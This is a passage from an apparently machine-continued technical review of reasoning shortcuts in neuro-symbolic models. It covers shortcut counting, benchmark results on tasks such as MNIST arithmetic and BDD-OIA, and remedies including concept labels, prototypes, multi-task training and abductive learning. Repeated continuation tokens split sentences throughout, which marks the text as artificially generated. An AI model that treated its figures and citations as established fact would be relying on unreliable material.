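The only pairs of different digits that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to n₀ and n₃, with the other going to n₁ and n₂, and each pair can be in either order. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one mappings, seven of which are shortcuts.

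If the developer adds the constraint φ(n₁) = 1, then n₂ must be 2, and n₀ and n₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order, which leaves two mappings. The main text gives four, which is correct only if different outputs can map to the same digit, since n₀ can then be any of the four digits. An appendix to the extended version gives the correct number.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino looked for a simple condition that would rule out shortcuts. They call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping any two names in a valid mapping always makes it invalid. The constraints in the four-output example are not discriminative, because swapping 1 and 2 turns the intended mapping (0, 1, 2, 3) into (0, 2, 1, 3), which is also valid.

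Any task without shortcuts passes the test. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, swapping two of its names produces a different mapping, which is therefore invalid.

But a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. For example, a task might have three outputs and the digits 0, 1 and 2, with the rule that each output is one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the successor of 2. The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The task passes because swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one step does not. The test also fails to detect the shift by 5 in He and Li's remainder task, because that shift exchanges five pairs of digits at once.

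### Searching for shortcuts and removing them

Since no simple condition is enough, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino search for shortcuts directly. They use Answer Set Programming, where a user describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds assignments that qualify. Their program gives every output one name, forbids violations of the constraints, and excludes the intended mapping. Any solution the solver finds is therefore a shortcut. If it finds none and the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for.

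A repair procedure can then remove the shortcuts. In each round, it picks one shortcut, finds an output to which that shortcut assigns the wrong name, and adds a constraint that ties that output to its correct name. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so a task with k shortcuts needs at most k rounds. The four-output example needs only two rounds, one for n₁ and one for n₀. In practice, adding such a constraint usually means labeling some images with the correct concept.

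No known algorithm solves these problems quickly in every case, although many individual tasks are easy. Checking a proposed shortcut is easy, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Choosing the smallest set of repairs from a given list is NP-hard.

A developer can identify the intended mapping by asking an expert to name some of the outputs. With r possible names, each answer can separate the valid mappings into at most r groups, so distinguishing k + 1 mappings takes at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up. The number needed never exceeds the number of outputs on which the valid mappings differ. In the four-output example, the lower limit is 2 and the upper limit is 4. Asking about n₀ and n₁ is enough, but asking about n₃ after n₀ adds no information,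 because the first constraint already determines n₃ from n₀.

The table shows results for eight tasks. The search stopped at 10,000 mappings, and the repairs were for the version where outputs can share names.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, names can repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Names fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
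| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky, simplified | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The count of 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd matches the earlier calculation, which gave 36 readings including the correct one. The only one-to-one shortcut maps every even digit to an odd one and every odd digit to an even one.

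MNIST-Half has the same four sums as Takemura and Inoue's addition experiment. A search limited to one-to-one mappings misses both of its wrong readings because each merges two digits. Unless something prevents a network from merging concepts, the developer should let the search give different concepts the same name.

On the Kandinsky and BDD-OIA tasks, repair had to fix every name, so it saved no labeling effort. On CLE4EVR, choosing repairs at random worked in 80 percent of runs and fixed about seven of the eight names on average.

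The last four rows are less informative than the first four. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino derived their constraints from only two to eight invented examples per task, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, also objects that the theory assumes all outputs take their values from one list. CLE4EVR has separate lists for colours, shapes, materials and sizes. In BDD-OIA, each of the 21 outputs is a yes-or-no detector, so they can't all have different values.

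Xu replaced the single list with a separate one for each output and tested whether the resulting theory predicts where trained models make hidden errors. On digit arithmetic tasks, with ten models per task, 94 test examples had the right label but wrong digits. All of them had a product of 0, which doesn't change when one digit is misread if the other is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played this role instead of 0, the errors moved to 7. Ordinary misreadings explain much of this, since independent errors at the models' own error rates would give 6.2 such examples per model, compared with the 9.4 observed. These were also misreadings of individual examples, so they are weaker evidence about consistent remappings.

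### Comparing learned concepts with labels

If some test images have concept labels, a developer can directly measure concept accuracy, which is the share of concept values that the model gets right. This accuracy can be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. If 5 percent of images contain a pedestrian, a model that never detects one is 95 percent accurate on that concept, but its F1 score for detecting pedestrians is 0.

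A confusion matrix shows which mistakes the model makes, with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one. If the model is correct, all examples fall on the diagonal. If it consistently reads 4 as 9, the examples of 4 fall in the column for 9. If it merges several digits, the examples of those digits all fall in the same column.

Bortolotti and colleagues summarise merging with a single number, concept collapse:

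collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of concept values in the matrix, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. A model that classifies all ten digits as either 0 or 1 has a collapse of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On addition with separate even and odd pairs, DeepProbLog had an average collapse of 0.61, so it predicted only about four of the ten digits.

A model can have a collapse of 0 and still get the concepts wrong. If it gives every digit a different wrong name, it still uses all ten names. In an experiment with XOR of four bits, DeepProbLog predicted 99 percent of labels correctly and had a collapse of 0.01, but it got only 51 percent of the bits right. Each bit had its own network, so the model could flip any even number of bits without changing the label. Six of the eight maps that fit the labels flip exactly two bits, which would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

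Collapse is also sensitive to details of the test set. A value counts as used even if the model predicts it only once, so a few stray errors can hide severe merging. Collapse can also be too high when some values are missing from the test set. Suppose the test images show only the five even digits and the model reads each as a different odd digit. The matrix then covers all ten digits, but the model predicts only five of them, so collapse is 0.5 even though the model merged no digits.

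Calibration measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 99 percent sure of every concept but right only 40 percent of the time, the error is 59 percentage points. For dashcam images, *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports an error of 84 percent for all concepts taken together, which the paper's method reduced to 58 percent. Low calibration error doesn't imply accurate concepts, since a model that is 50 percent sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

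All these measures need concept labels, though not necessarily many. With 100 randomly chosen labels for one concept, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. Rare concepts and rare combinations of concepts need a larger or more targeted sample.

### Comparing separately trained models

A developer who has no concept labels can train several models from different random starting points and compare their concepts on the same images. If two models both predict "stop" for an image, but one detects a pedestrian and the other a red light, at least one of them has the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that when a task has many shortcuts, separate models are likely to learn different ones.

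One way to measure disagreement is to average the models' probabilities for each combination of concepts and calculate the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ_c p̄(c | x) · ln p̄(c | x)

Here p̄(c | x) is the average probability of combination c for image x. If both models assign probability 1 to the same combination, H is 0. If one assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian only" and the other to "red light only", each of these two combinations has an average probability of 0.5 and H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Entropy also rises when the individual models spread probability over several combinations, so a high value doesn't always mean that they disagree.

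If two models fit the data perfectly but disagree on the concepts in the training data, the task has a shortcut, because without shortcuts all such models would agree. Real models rarely fit perfectly, so some disagreement may come from ordinary errors. When the rules are fixed, the concepts have fixed names and can be compared directly. If the models learn their own rules, the developer has to match up their concepts first.

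Agreement between models does not prove that their concepts are correct, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. For example, several copies of the early DeepProbLog model that read every digit as 0 would agree completely and still be wrong.

Models can also agree by chance. If two maps fit a task and training is equally likely to find either, five models will all learn the same map in 1 of 16 cases, and in half of those cases it will be the wrong one. With eight equally likely maps, five models will all agree in only 1 of 4,096 cases. A majority vote can still be wrong, since most of the models may have learned shortcuts. Some methods train the models to disagree so that they don't all learn the same shortcut.

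### The rsbench suite

countrss and the collapse metric are part of rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. Before then, data sets with known shortcuts were scattered across separate studies, and few included test data that would expose the harm.

The arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits. In MNAdd-Half and MNAdd-EvenOdd, the training data contain only some pairs of digits. In MNMath, the model must predict the results of several equations at once. In MNLogic, the digits are bits and the label is whether they satisfy a logical formula, which can be randomly generated. In Kand-Logic, the model must predict whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. CLE4EVR uses rendered three-dimensional objects.

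The two driving tasks are BDD-OIA, which contains about 23,000 real dashcam images, and SDD-OIA, which uses computer-generated scenes instead so that researchers can control which combinations appear. For most tasks, researchers can also change the rules and generate test data with combinations missing from training.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five kinds of model on SDD-OIA. Three had no fixed rules: a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary neural network, and a small network that used image features from CLIP, a pretrained model. The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then derives the label from them with a learned layer. It received concept labels for about 700 examples. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, and its last column is for the ambulance scenario described earlier.

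| Model | Label score | Concept score | Collapse | Label score, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 0.81 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 0.68 | 45 |
| Neural network | 93 | 44 | 0.43 | 47 |
| CLIP features | 90 | 43 | 0.23 | 81 |

In a 2024 study by Bortolotti and colleagues, none of the five models learned good concepts, and all did worse on the ambulance scenario than on the original task. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts but the lowest label scores. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's learned layer, which was too simple for the traffic rules.

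The concept scores in the last two rows are less reliable because those networks don't output concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted the concepts with TCAV, which looks for a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to each concept. They caution that TCAV can misrepresent what a network has learned, even when TCAV's classifiers do well on held-out data.

rsbench has other gaps. Its tasks all allow shortcuts by design, so they can't show how common shortcuts are in practice. BDD-OIA, the only task with real street scenes, is also the only one that countrss can't handle, and it has no test set for changed conditions. The 2024 release also left out visual Sudoku and ROAD-R, a set of road videos with logical requirements.

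*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rsbench to test whether language models can turn a written description of a task into logical rules. The extended benchmark gives the models the name and meaning of every variable, so it does not test whether they can ground the symbols.

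## How much do concept labels, prototypes and extra tasks help?

Concept labels, prototypes, better rules and extra tasks can remove shortcuts, but they need annotation or expertise that an ordinary training set doesn't provide. The counting formula requires that β(α(g)) = β(g), and concept labels and prototypes add further conditions on α. New rules and extra tasks change β, so fewer maps α give the right labels.

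### Labeling the concepts

With concept labels, training also penalises the extractor for misreading a labelled concept, so α must return the true value wherever a label exists. If annotators label every concept in every possible combination, only the correct map remains. With fewer labels, the result depends on the extractor.

Under the stricter driving rule, seven combinations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit. If annotators label n of the seven, a flexible network has to read those correctly, but it can still map each of the others to any of the seven, which leaves 7⁷⁻ⁿ maps. With six combinations labeled, seven maps still fit, and six of them are wrong. In digit addition, a network that reads both images together would need labels for 98 of the 100 pairs. The exceptions are (0, 0) and (9, 9), because no other pair has the same sum as either of them. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there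 are about two million combinations.

A disentangled extractor needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair. In the task with separate even and odd pairs, labels for the 4s and 9s leave only the correct one of the 36 readings, because the sums then determine the other digits.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried this with disentangled extractors. The table shows their concept F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over ten runs. The last row shows results with an added penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits.

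| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels for 4 and 9, plus penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The labels ruled out every shortcut in theory but did little on their own. DeepProbLog still misread the 4s and 9s and got many sums wrong, so it had not reached the best solution. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the main objective, and the experimenters gave them a weight of only 0.01. The semantic-loss model predicts the sum with a separate network, which probably let it fit the sums without reading the digits correctly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern, with scores of 1, 22 and 12 for labels alone and 96, 31 and 98 for labels with the penalty.

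### Why labels fell short on real driving data

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 60.5. Marconato and colleagues also trained an extractor on the concept labels alone, then froze it to keep later training on the action labels from teaching it a shortcut. This extractor scored 60.3, so shortcuts can't be the main reason that concept scores stop at about 60.

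The annotations are a more likely reason. Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that many concepts are rare. For example, only 116 of 16,080 training frames have the label for a person in the way. Some frames are labelled both "move forward" and "stop", which exclude each other. Others have a label for a rider who is only recognisable as an obstacle from earlier frames, which the model doesn't receive.

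The labels also record only why the car stopped. If pedestrians are crossing but the car is waiting for a red light, the frame may have no pedestrian label. An extractor that learned these labels perfectly would tend to miss pedestrians at red lights, where the ambulance described earlier needs to detect them, so more labels of this kind would not make the concepts safe to reuse.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists concept supervision as preventing all shortcuts on arithmetic, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks, but not on BDD-OIA. Developers can reduce the labeling work by labeling the concepts a model predicts with the least confidence, or by taking labels from a pretrained model, though those labels may contain errors.

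### One labeled example per concept

Prototypes are a way to get more out of a few labels. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia, a network turns each image into a vector z, called an embedding. The prototype m_c of a concept c is the average embedding of its labeled examples. The model then assigns probabilities by distance:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and is far from all the others, the network classifies it as a 4 with probability 0.88. The network is trained both to classify the labeled examples correctly and to predict concepts that satisfy the rules on the unlabeled data.

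A theorem in the study describes how the rules move an embedding during training. If L is the loss from the rules and y_c is the probability of concept c, the gradient is

∇_z L = 2 Σ_c (∂L/∂y_c) · y_c · (m_c − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of the prototypes, weighted by their probabilities. The factor y_c makes distant prototypes count for little. If an image looks like a 4, the rules mostly adjust its position relative to the 4 and similar digits.

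Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that standard networks lack this property, but an ordinary softmax layer has a gradient of the same form. When the squared distance is multiplied out, the ‖z‖² terms cancel, leaving an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2m_c. The two differ in where the weights come from. An ordinary layer can learn to attach the name "4" to images of 9s without penalty, whereas a prototype network would have to place the labeled 4 among the 9s, which the first training objective penalises.

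The guarantee assumes clusterability, which means that all images of a concept are closest to the same prototype and images of different concepts are closest to different prototypes, although the clusters may have the wrong concept names. One labeled image is then enough to identify the concept for its whole cluster, so it removes as many shortcuts as labeling every occurrence of that concept. With one labeled example of every concept, only the correct map fits.

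Much of the guarantee comes from assuming clusters that don't merge concepts, and the proof doesn't show that training will produce such clusters. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that good prototypes may be hard to find for concepts without a clear visual form.

The table shows concept F1 scores, out of 100, over ten runs. For the first two tasks, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled one image per concept. The middle column is for ordinary networks that they first trained on the same labels. On the first two tasks, this training included more than 150 altered copies of the images.

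| Task and method | No concept labels | Pretrained on labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Even and odd sums, semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Even and odd sums, Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

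On Kand-Logic, which uses simple coloured shapes, pretraining gave almost the same concept scores as prototypes, so most of the gain came from the labels. Prototypes had a much larger advantage over pretraining on the digit task, but part of it may come from using the labeled images throughout training. When ordinary networks were trained on those images again before every pass through the data, scores reached 94 with the semantic loss and 81 with DeepProbLog, but only 19 with Logic Tensor Networks.

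The method also needs an example of nearly every concept. For a concept without one, it places a prototype at random near the average of the others. On Kand-Logic, leaving out the examples for one concept lowered the scores from 90–94 to 64–73, and leaving them out for two lowered the scores to 41–55.

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts. The concept score doubled, but only to 16, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs, and the action score fell from 61 to 41. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more concept values without getting most of them right. (The score of 8 without labels is far below the 39.4 in the 2023 study, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

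### Soft-PNet

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) introduces Soft-PNet, which also uses one labeled example per concept and altered copies of that example. Earlier prototype methods need a loss function written for each task's rules. Soft-PNet instead uses a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules, and scores the ones that fit the label by how well they match the prototypes.

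Suppose the images show a 4 and a 6, and the label is 10. The prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 9, and the second image 0.5 for 6 and 0.2 for 1. The pair (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and (9, 1) scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If these are the only candidates and their scores are simply normalised to sum to 1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.17. Training moves the first image's prediction towards 0.83 for 4 and 0.17 for 9, and the next round starts from the improved prediction.

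The table shows concept accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations. The middle column is a rerun of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes with the semantic loss. The first column is an earlier method that also searches for valid combinations but has no prototypes.

| Task | Search without prototypes | Prototypes and semantic loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 85.4% ± 17.2 | 96.4% ± 6.3 |
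| Visual Sudoku (4 × 4) | 31.8% ± 16.0 | 98.8% ± 0.3 | 98.6% ± 0.6 |
| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5% ± 2.3 | 90.3% ± 2.2 |

Soft-PNet did better only on the digit task, and that comparison depends on the Soft-PNet study's own rerun. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98 percent for the same combination, with a standard deviation of 1. The Soft-PNet study attributes the wide spread in its rerun to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. If that is right, a labeled image of every digit doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts on this task, though in theory it should.

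On Sudoku, Soft-PNet's digit accuracy fell from 98.6 to 90.0 percent without the prototype anchor, and to 73.0 percent when the method kept only one candidate per puzzle. These results don't quite support the study's description of the prototypes as the most important part of the method.

Soft-PNet took about half as long per training pass on Sudoku as the semantic loss with prototypes, but a developer has to generate a varied list of valid combinations, which may be difficult for irregular rules. The study leaves BDD-OIA to future work.

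### Editing the rules

A developer can add more domain knowledge to the prior knowledge, which changes β. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest in their survey a rule that red and green lights are never on together. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights would report a red and a green light at once, which the rule forbids.

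Forbidding red and green together removes some shortcuts, but not all. Suppose the driving rule is the simpler one, which ignores green lights, and the data contain all six combinations without red and green together. Two of these mean "go" and four mean "stop". Without the constraint, the model can still output red and green together, so 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 maps fit the data. With it, 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 maps fit.

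One of the remaining maps swaps pedestrians and red lights and never reports a green light, so it satisfies the new rule without being constrained by it, like the digit classifier that did not learn 6s. The new rule removes the swap only if something else, such as concept labels for green lights, makes the model detect green lights.

Editing the rules requires no annotation, but an expert has to find a true statement that separates the confused concepts. A false statement could also exclude the correct concepts. The survey lists no tests of rule editing on its benchmark tasks.

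Developers can't remove the ambiguity in the addition task by editing the constraints. Any further statement about two digits and their sum either already follows from addition, and so excludes nothing new, or is false for some pairs. The ambiguity comes from addition itself, so developers have to require the model to predict something besides the sum.

### Several tasks at once

In multi-task training, one extractor supplies the concepts for several tasks, each with its own rule and labels. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is equivalent to training on a single task that combines all the rules. A map fits only if it gives the right label in every task, so adding a task cannot increase the number of shortcuts.

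How much it helps depends on the tasks. With the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), the sums 9 and 5 allow 60 readings. The products 20 and 6 exclude most of these. If two numbers have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, they solve

t² − 9t + 20 = (t − 4)(t − 5) = 0

so one is 4 and the other is 5. However, the equation doesn't say which is which. The model can read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20. It can swap 3 and 2 in the same way, which leaves four readings.

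Marconato and colleagues state in their survey that the sum and the product leave only the correct reading of these two pairs. This is a mistake, since swapping the digits in a pair changes neither the sum nor the product. A third label for whether the first digit is larger rules out the swapped readings.

| Labels for each pair | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
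| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, first digit larger? | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum, product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product, first digit larger? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the product together can be enough if the pairs share digits. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums alone allow two readings, the correct one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products alone don't constrain the reading of the 2, because 0 times any digit is 0. Using both labels leaves only the correct reading, because the 0 appears in two pairs with different sums and so can't trade places with both partners.

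The table shows the concept F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

When trained on the product label alone, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks never recognised a 2, the digit that the products do not determine. When trained on both labels, all three methods classified the digits nearly perfectly without concept labels. The task is very small, though, with only three pairs and four digits.

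The driving model could also learn from a second task. Suppose each image had two labels, one for an ordinary car and one for the emergency ambulance, which stops only for pedestrians. If red lights and pedestrians are the only concepts, the ordinary labels allow 27 maps. Adding the ambulance labels reduces these to four, which all detect every pedestrian and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present.

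Someone would have to decide what an ambulance should do in each image, which may be no easier than labeling the pedestrians. The survey lists multi-task training as effective on digit arithmetic and untested on Kandinsky, CLEVR and BDD-OIA.

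## How far do remedies without concept labels go?

Concept labels are expensive, so developers would prefer remedies that use only the data and rules they already have. Most of these remedies change the extractor or the training objective. They can stop a model from confusing two objects or merging several concepts, but they can't stop it from consistently calling a concept by the wrong name.

### Processing objects separately

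A disentangled extractor processes each object separately, so its output for one object can't depend on another. In digit addition, this prevents it from swapping the two digits, which a network that processes both images together can do because 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 have the same sum. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues described earlier, switching to a disentangled extractor eliminated shortcuts on three-bit XOR and full digit addition.

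Applying the same classifier to each object shrinks the set of maps from images to concepts that the network can learn. Suppose an image shows two objects, each of them red or blue and either a cube or a ball, and the label is whether the objects are identical. Of the 16 combinations, 4 have the label "yes" and 12 have the label "no", so 4⁴ × 12¹² (about 2.3 quadrillion) maps fit the labels. With a shared classifier, only 24 maps fit, one for each way of giving the four kinds of object four different descriptions.

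The 23 wrong readers confuse properties within an object. One reports colour as shape and shape as colour, so it describes a red ball as a blue cube. Separate processing has no effect on such errors. It also does not remove the double flip in two-bit XOR or the 35 wrong readings in the task with separate even and odd sums. The July 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues lists separate processing as failing to prevent all shortcuts on the Kandinsky tasks.

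Street scenes are harder than pairs of digits to divide into objects. A developer needs either bounding boxes, which data sets rarely include, or an object detector, whose mistakes add noise to training. Detectors usually learn from objects that people have labeled, so using one still depends on some annotation.

### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

Reconstruction discourages merging, because the second network, the decoder, can't redraw two different digits correctly from the same name. In the earlier example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, this excludes 24 of the 60 readings. The remaining 36 include one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. This reading gets both sums right and gives every digit a different name, so the decoder can learn to draw a 2 when it receives a "4".

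Reconstruction should help more in the task with separate even and odd sums. Of the 36 readings that fit those sums, only the correct one and the one that reverses even and odd digits keep all ten digits distinct. When Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction on this task in 2023, concept F1 scores stayed near 0 for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The reversed reading would score this low because it gets every digit wrong, but so would several readings that merge digits. This result conflicts with the survey, which lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on digit addition tasks.

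The decoder may also receive too much information. If the style description supplied with the concepts reveals the digit, the model can give different digits the same concept and still redraw them. For street scenes, by contrast, Marconato and colleagues note that redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which is hard to do from the raw image.

Contrastive learning has the same goal but doesn't use a decoder. It makes altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it slightly, and trains the extractor to give the copies the same concepts and other images different ones. This discourages merging, but a model that gives each digit a consistent wrong name still meets both requirements.

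The method can also introduce errors. If a rotation turns a 6 into a 9, training rewards the extractor for giving both the same name. With ten equally common digits, about one in ten of the "other" images shows the same digit as the original, and training pushes the two apart. The survey gives no formal guarantee for contrastive learning and lists it as untested on its benchmark tasks.

### Entropy and smoothing

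Entropy maximisation rewards a model for using all concept combinations about equally often. Training averages the probability of each combination over a batch of images and increases the entropy H of the averaged distribution. H is calculated with the same formula as in the earlier comparison between models.

Suppose the four driving scenes (neither hazard, red light only, pedestrian only, both) are equally common. The correct model uses each combination a quarter of the time, so H is ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible value. The model that reports either hazard as a red light gets only 0.56. But the model that swaps the hazards also gets 1.39, and so does a model that can't tell a pedestrian from a red light but splits its probability equally among the three "stop" combinations whenever the car should stop.

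Equal use is also the wrong target for rare concepts. To maximise the entropy of the pedestrian concept, a model would have to predict a pedestrian in half of all images, but fewer than 1 percent of the BDD-OIA training frames have that label.

In 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, entropy maximisation raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 48.1, less than half the gain from concept labels. On the even and odd sums, scores with entropy maximisation stayed near 0 for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss but reached 53.9 for Logic Tensor Networks. The 53.9 would make sense if about half of the runs learned the correct reading and the rest the reversed one, though an average can't confirm this. Such a split would also explain why adding labels for just two digits to entropy maximisation raised the score to 98.6.

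Smoothing keeps the extractor from becoming too certain about any image. Yang and colleagues define it as a limit η on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities the extractor gives to concept combinations. With two hazards and η = 10, the model can give "go" a probability of at most 10/13, or 0.77, because each of the other three combinations must have at least a tenth of the right one's probability. So even a perfect extractor can't reach the maximum likelihood.

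The probability of "stop" can reach 30/31 (about 0.97), but only if all three "stop" combinations are equally probable. A flexible extractor trained on labels under this limit will therefore tend towards predictions that don't distinguish the hazards. According to the survey, an even split between two combinations with the same label, like those described earlier, also remains possible, since neither gets a probability above 0.5.

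The theory gives smoothing only limited support. In Yang and colleagues' upper bound on shortcut risk, the constant for smoothed extractors is ln η + ½ ln C, where C is the number of concept combinations. The bound holds for every extractor that meets the smoothing condition, even one that ranks a wrong combination first for every image, so it limits how confident the errors are but not how many there are.

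### Choosing pseudo-labels in abductive learning

In abductive learning, the reasoning module picks concept values to use as training targets, called pseudo-labels. When several combinations fit the label, a distance function determines which one the module picks. Suppose the label is 10 and the network predicts the digits 4 and 7. Changing one digit to make the sum 10 gives either (3, 7) or (4, 6). A function that counts changed digits ranks these pairs equally, whereas one based on the network's confidence favours the pair to which the network assigns a higher probability.

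The simplest option is to pick at random among all the combinations that fit. This can work because the digits appear in many sums. If all pairs are equally common, only the true value of a 4 fits every sum in which it appears. Random pseudo-labels for a 4 are then correct 13.9 percent of the time, while the most common wrong value, 3, comes up 12.2 percent of the time. This small difference can be enough for the network to learn.

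In the task with separate even and odd sums, 4 appears only with 6 and 8. Every value from 3 to 9 fits both sums equally often, so random pseudo-labels provide no evidence that the digit is a 4.

Yang and colleagues proved that abductive learning with random choice has a lower shortcut risk than methods such as DeepProbLog. However, the theorem compares both methods on the same network, so their concepts are equally good. Abductive learning has a lower risk only because shortcut risk subtracts the training loss, which is higher for abductive learning. For example, the uninformative driving extractor described earlier has a shortcut risk of 0.82 under DeepProbLog's loss and 0 under the abductive loss.

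A second theorem shows that the expected risk approaches zero as the chance of choosing any given wrong combination does. For that chance to be small, the distance function would already have to pick out the right concepts.

Yang and colleagues compared four ways to choose pseudo-labels on their six versions of digit addition. The table shows digit accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Choice of pseudo-label | Least ambiguous version | Most ambiguous version | Average of all six |
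|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.2% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Fewest changed digits | 80.6% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Network's own confidence | 89.6% | 4.0% | 58.0% |
| Pretrained network's confidence | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

DeepProbLog averaged 31.7 percent, which was worse than random choice, although its standard deviations were between 32 and 43 percentage points. Relying on the network's confidence worked well when few pairs fitted each sum, but it probably reinforced early mistakes when many pairs did.

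The pretrained network recognised only 38 percent of the digits by itself, but this was well above the 10 percent expected from guessing and enough to favour the right names among the candidates. A network can't learn what people call each digit without some form of labelling, so the best result in the table depends on outside information.

On BDD-OIA, concept accuracy rose from 57.7 percent with DeepProbLog to 77.0 percent with random choice and 85.1 percent with the pretrained network. These figures are hard to interpret because most concepts are rare. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that the average concept is present in about 12 percent of the frames. If the test frames are similar, a model that reported every concept as absent would be about 88 percent accurate.

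### Starting with easy examples

*Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses easy examples to narrow the candidates for harder ones. A sum of 0 has only one candidate, (0, 0), so the network can learn from it to recognise a 0. If the next example shows a 0 followed by a 1, with the sum 1, recognising the 0 rules out (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1).

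The method first trains a network in the ordinary way for six passes over the training data. The network may mislabel the digits, but it tends to give images of the same digit similar internal representations. The method links images whose representations are similar enough, then removes any candidate that conflicts with every candidate of a linked example. It then trains the network on the examples in order, from the fewest remaining candidates to the most.

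On full digit addition, the curriculum reached 99 percent digit accuracy, compared with 73 percent for random choice and 80 percent for fewest changes. On handwritten formulas with seven symbols and at least 50 candidate readings each, it reached 93.1 percent symbol accuracy, compared with 64.7 percent for fewest changes, and got 67.7 percent of results correct, compared with 39.0 percent.

The task with separate even and odd sums has no easy examples, so Wei and colleagues added ten that had only one candidate each.

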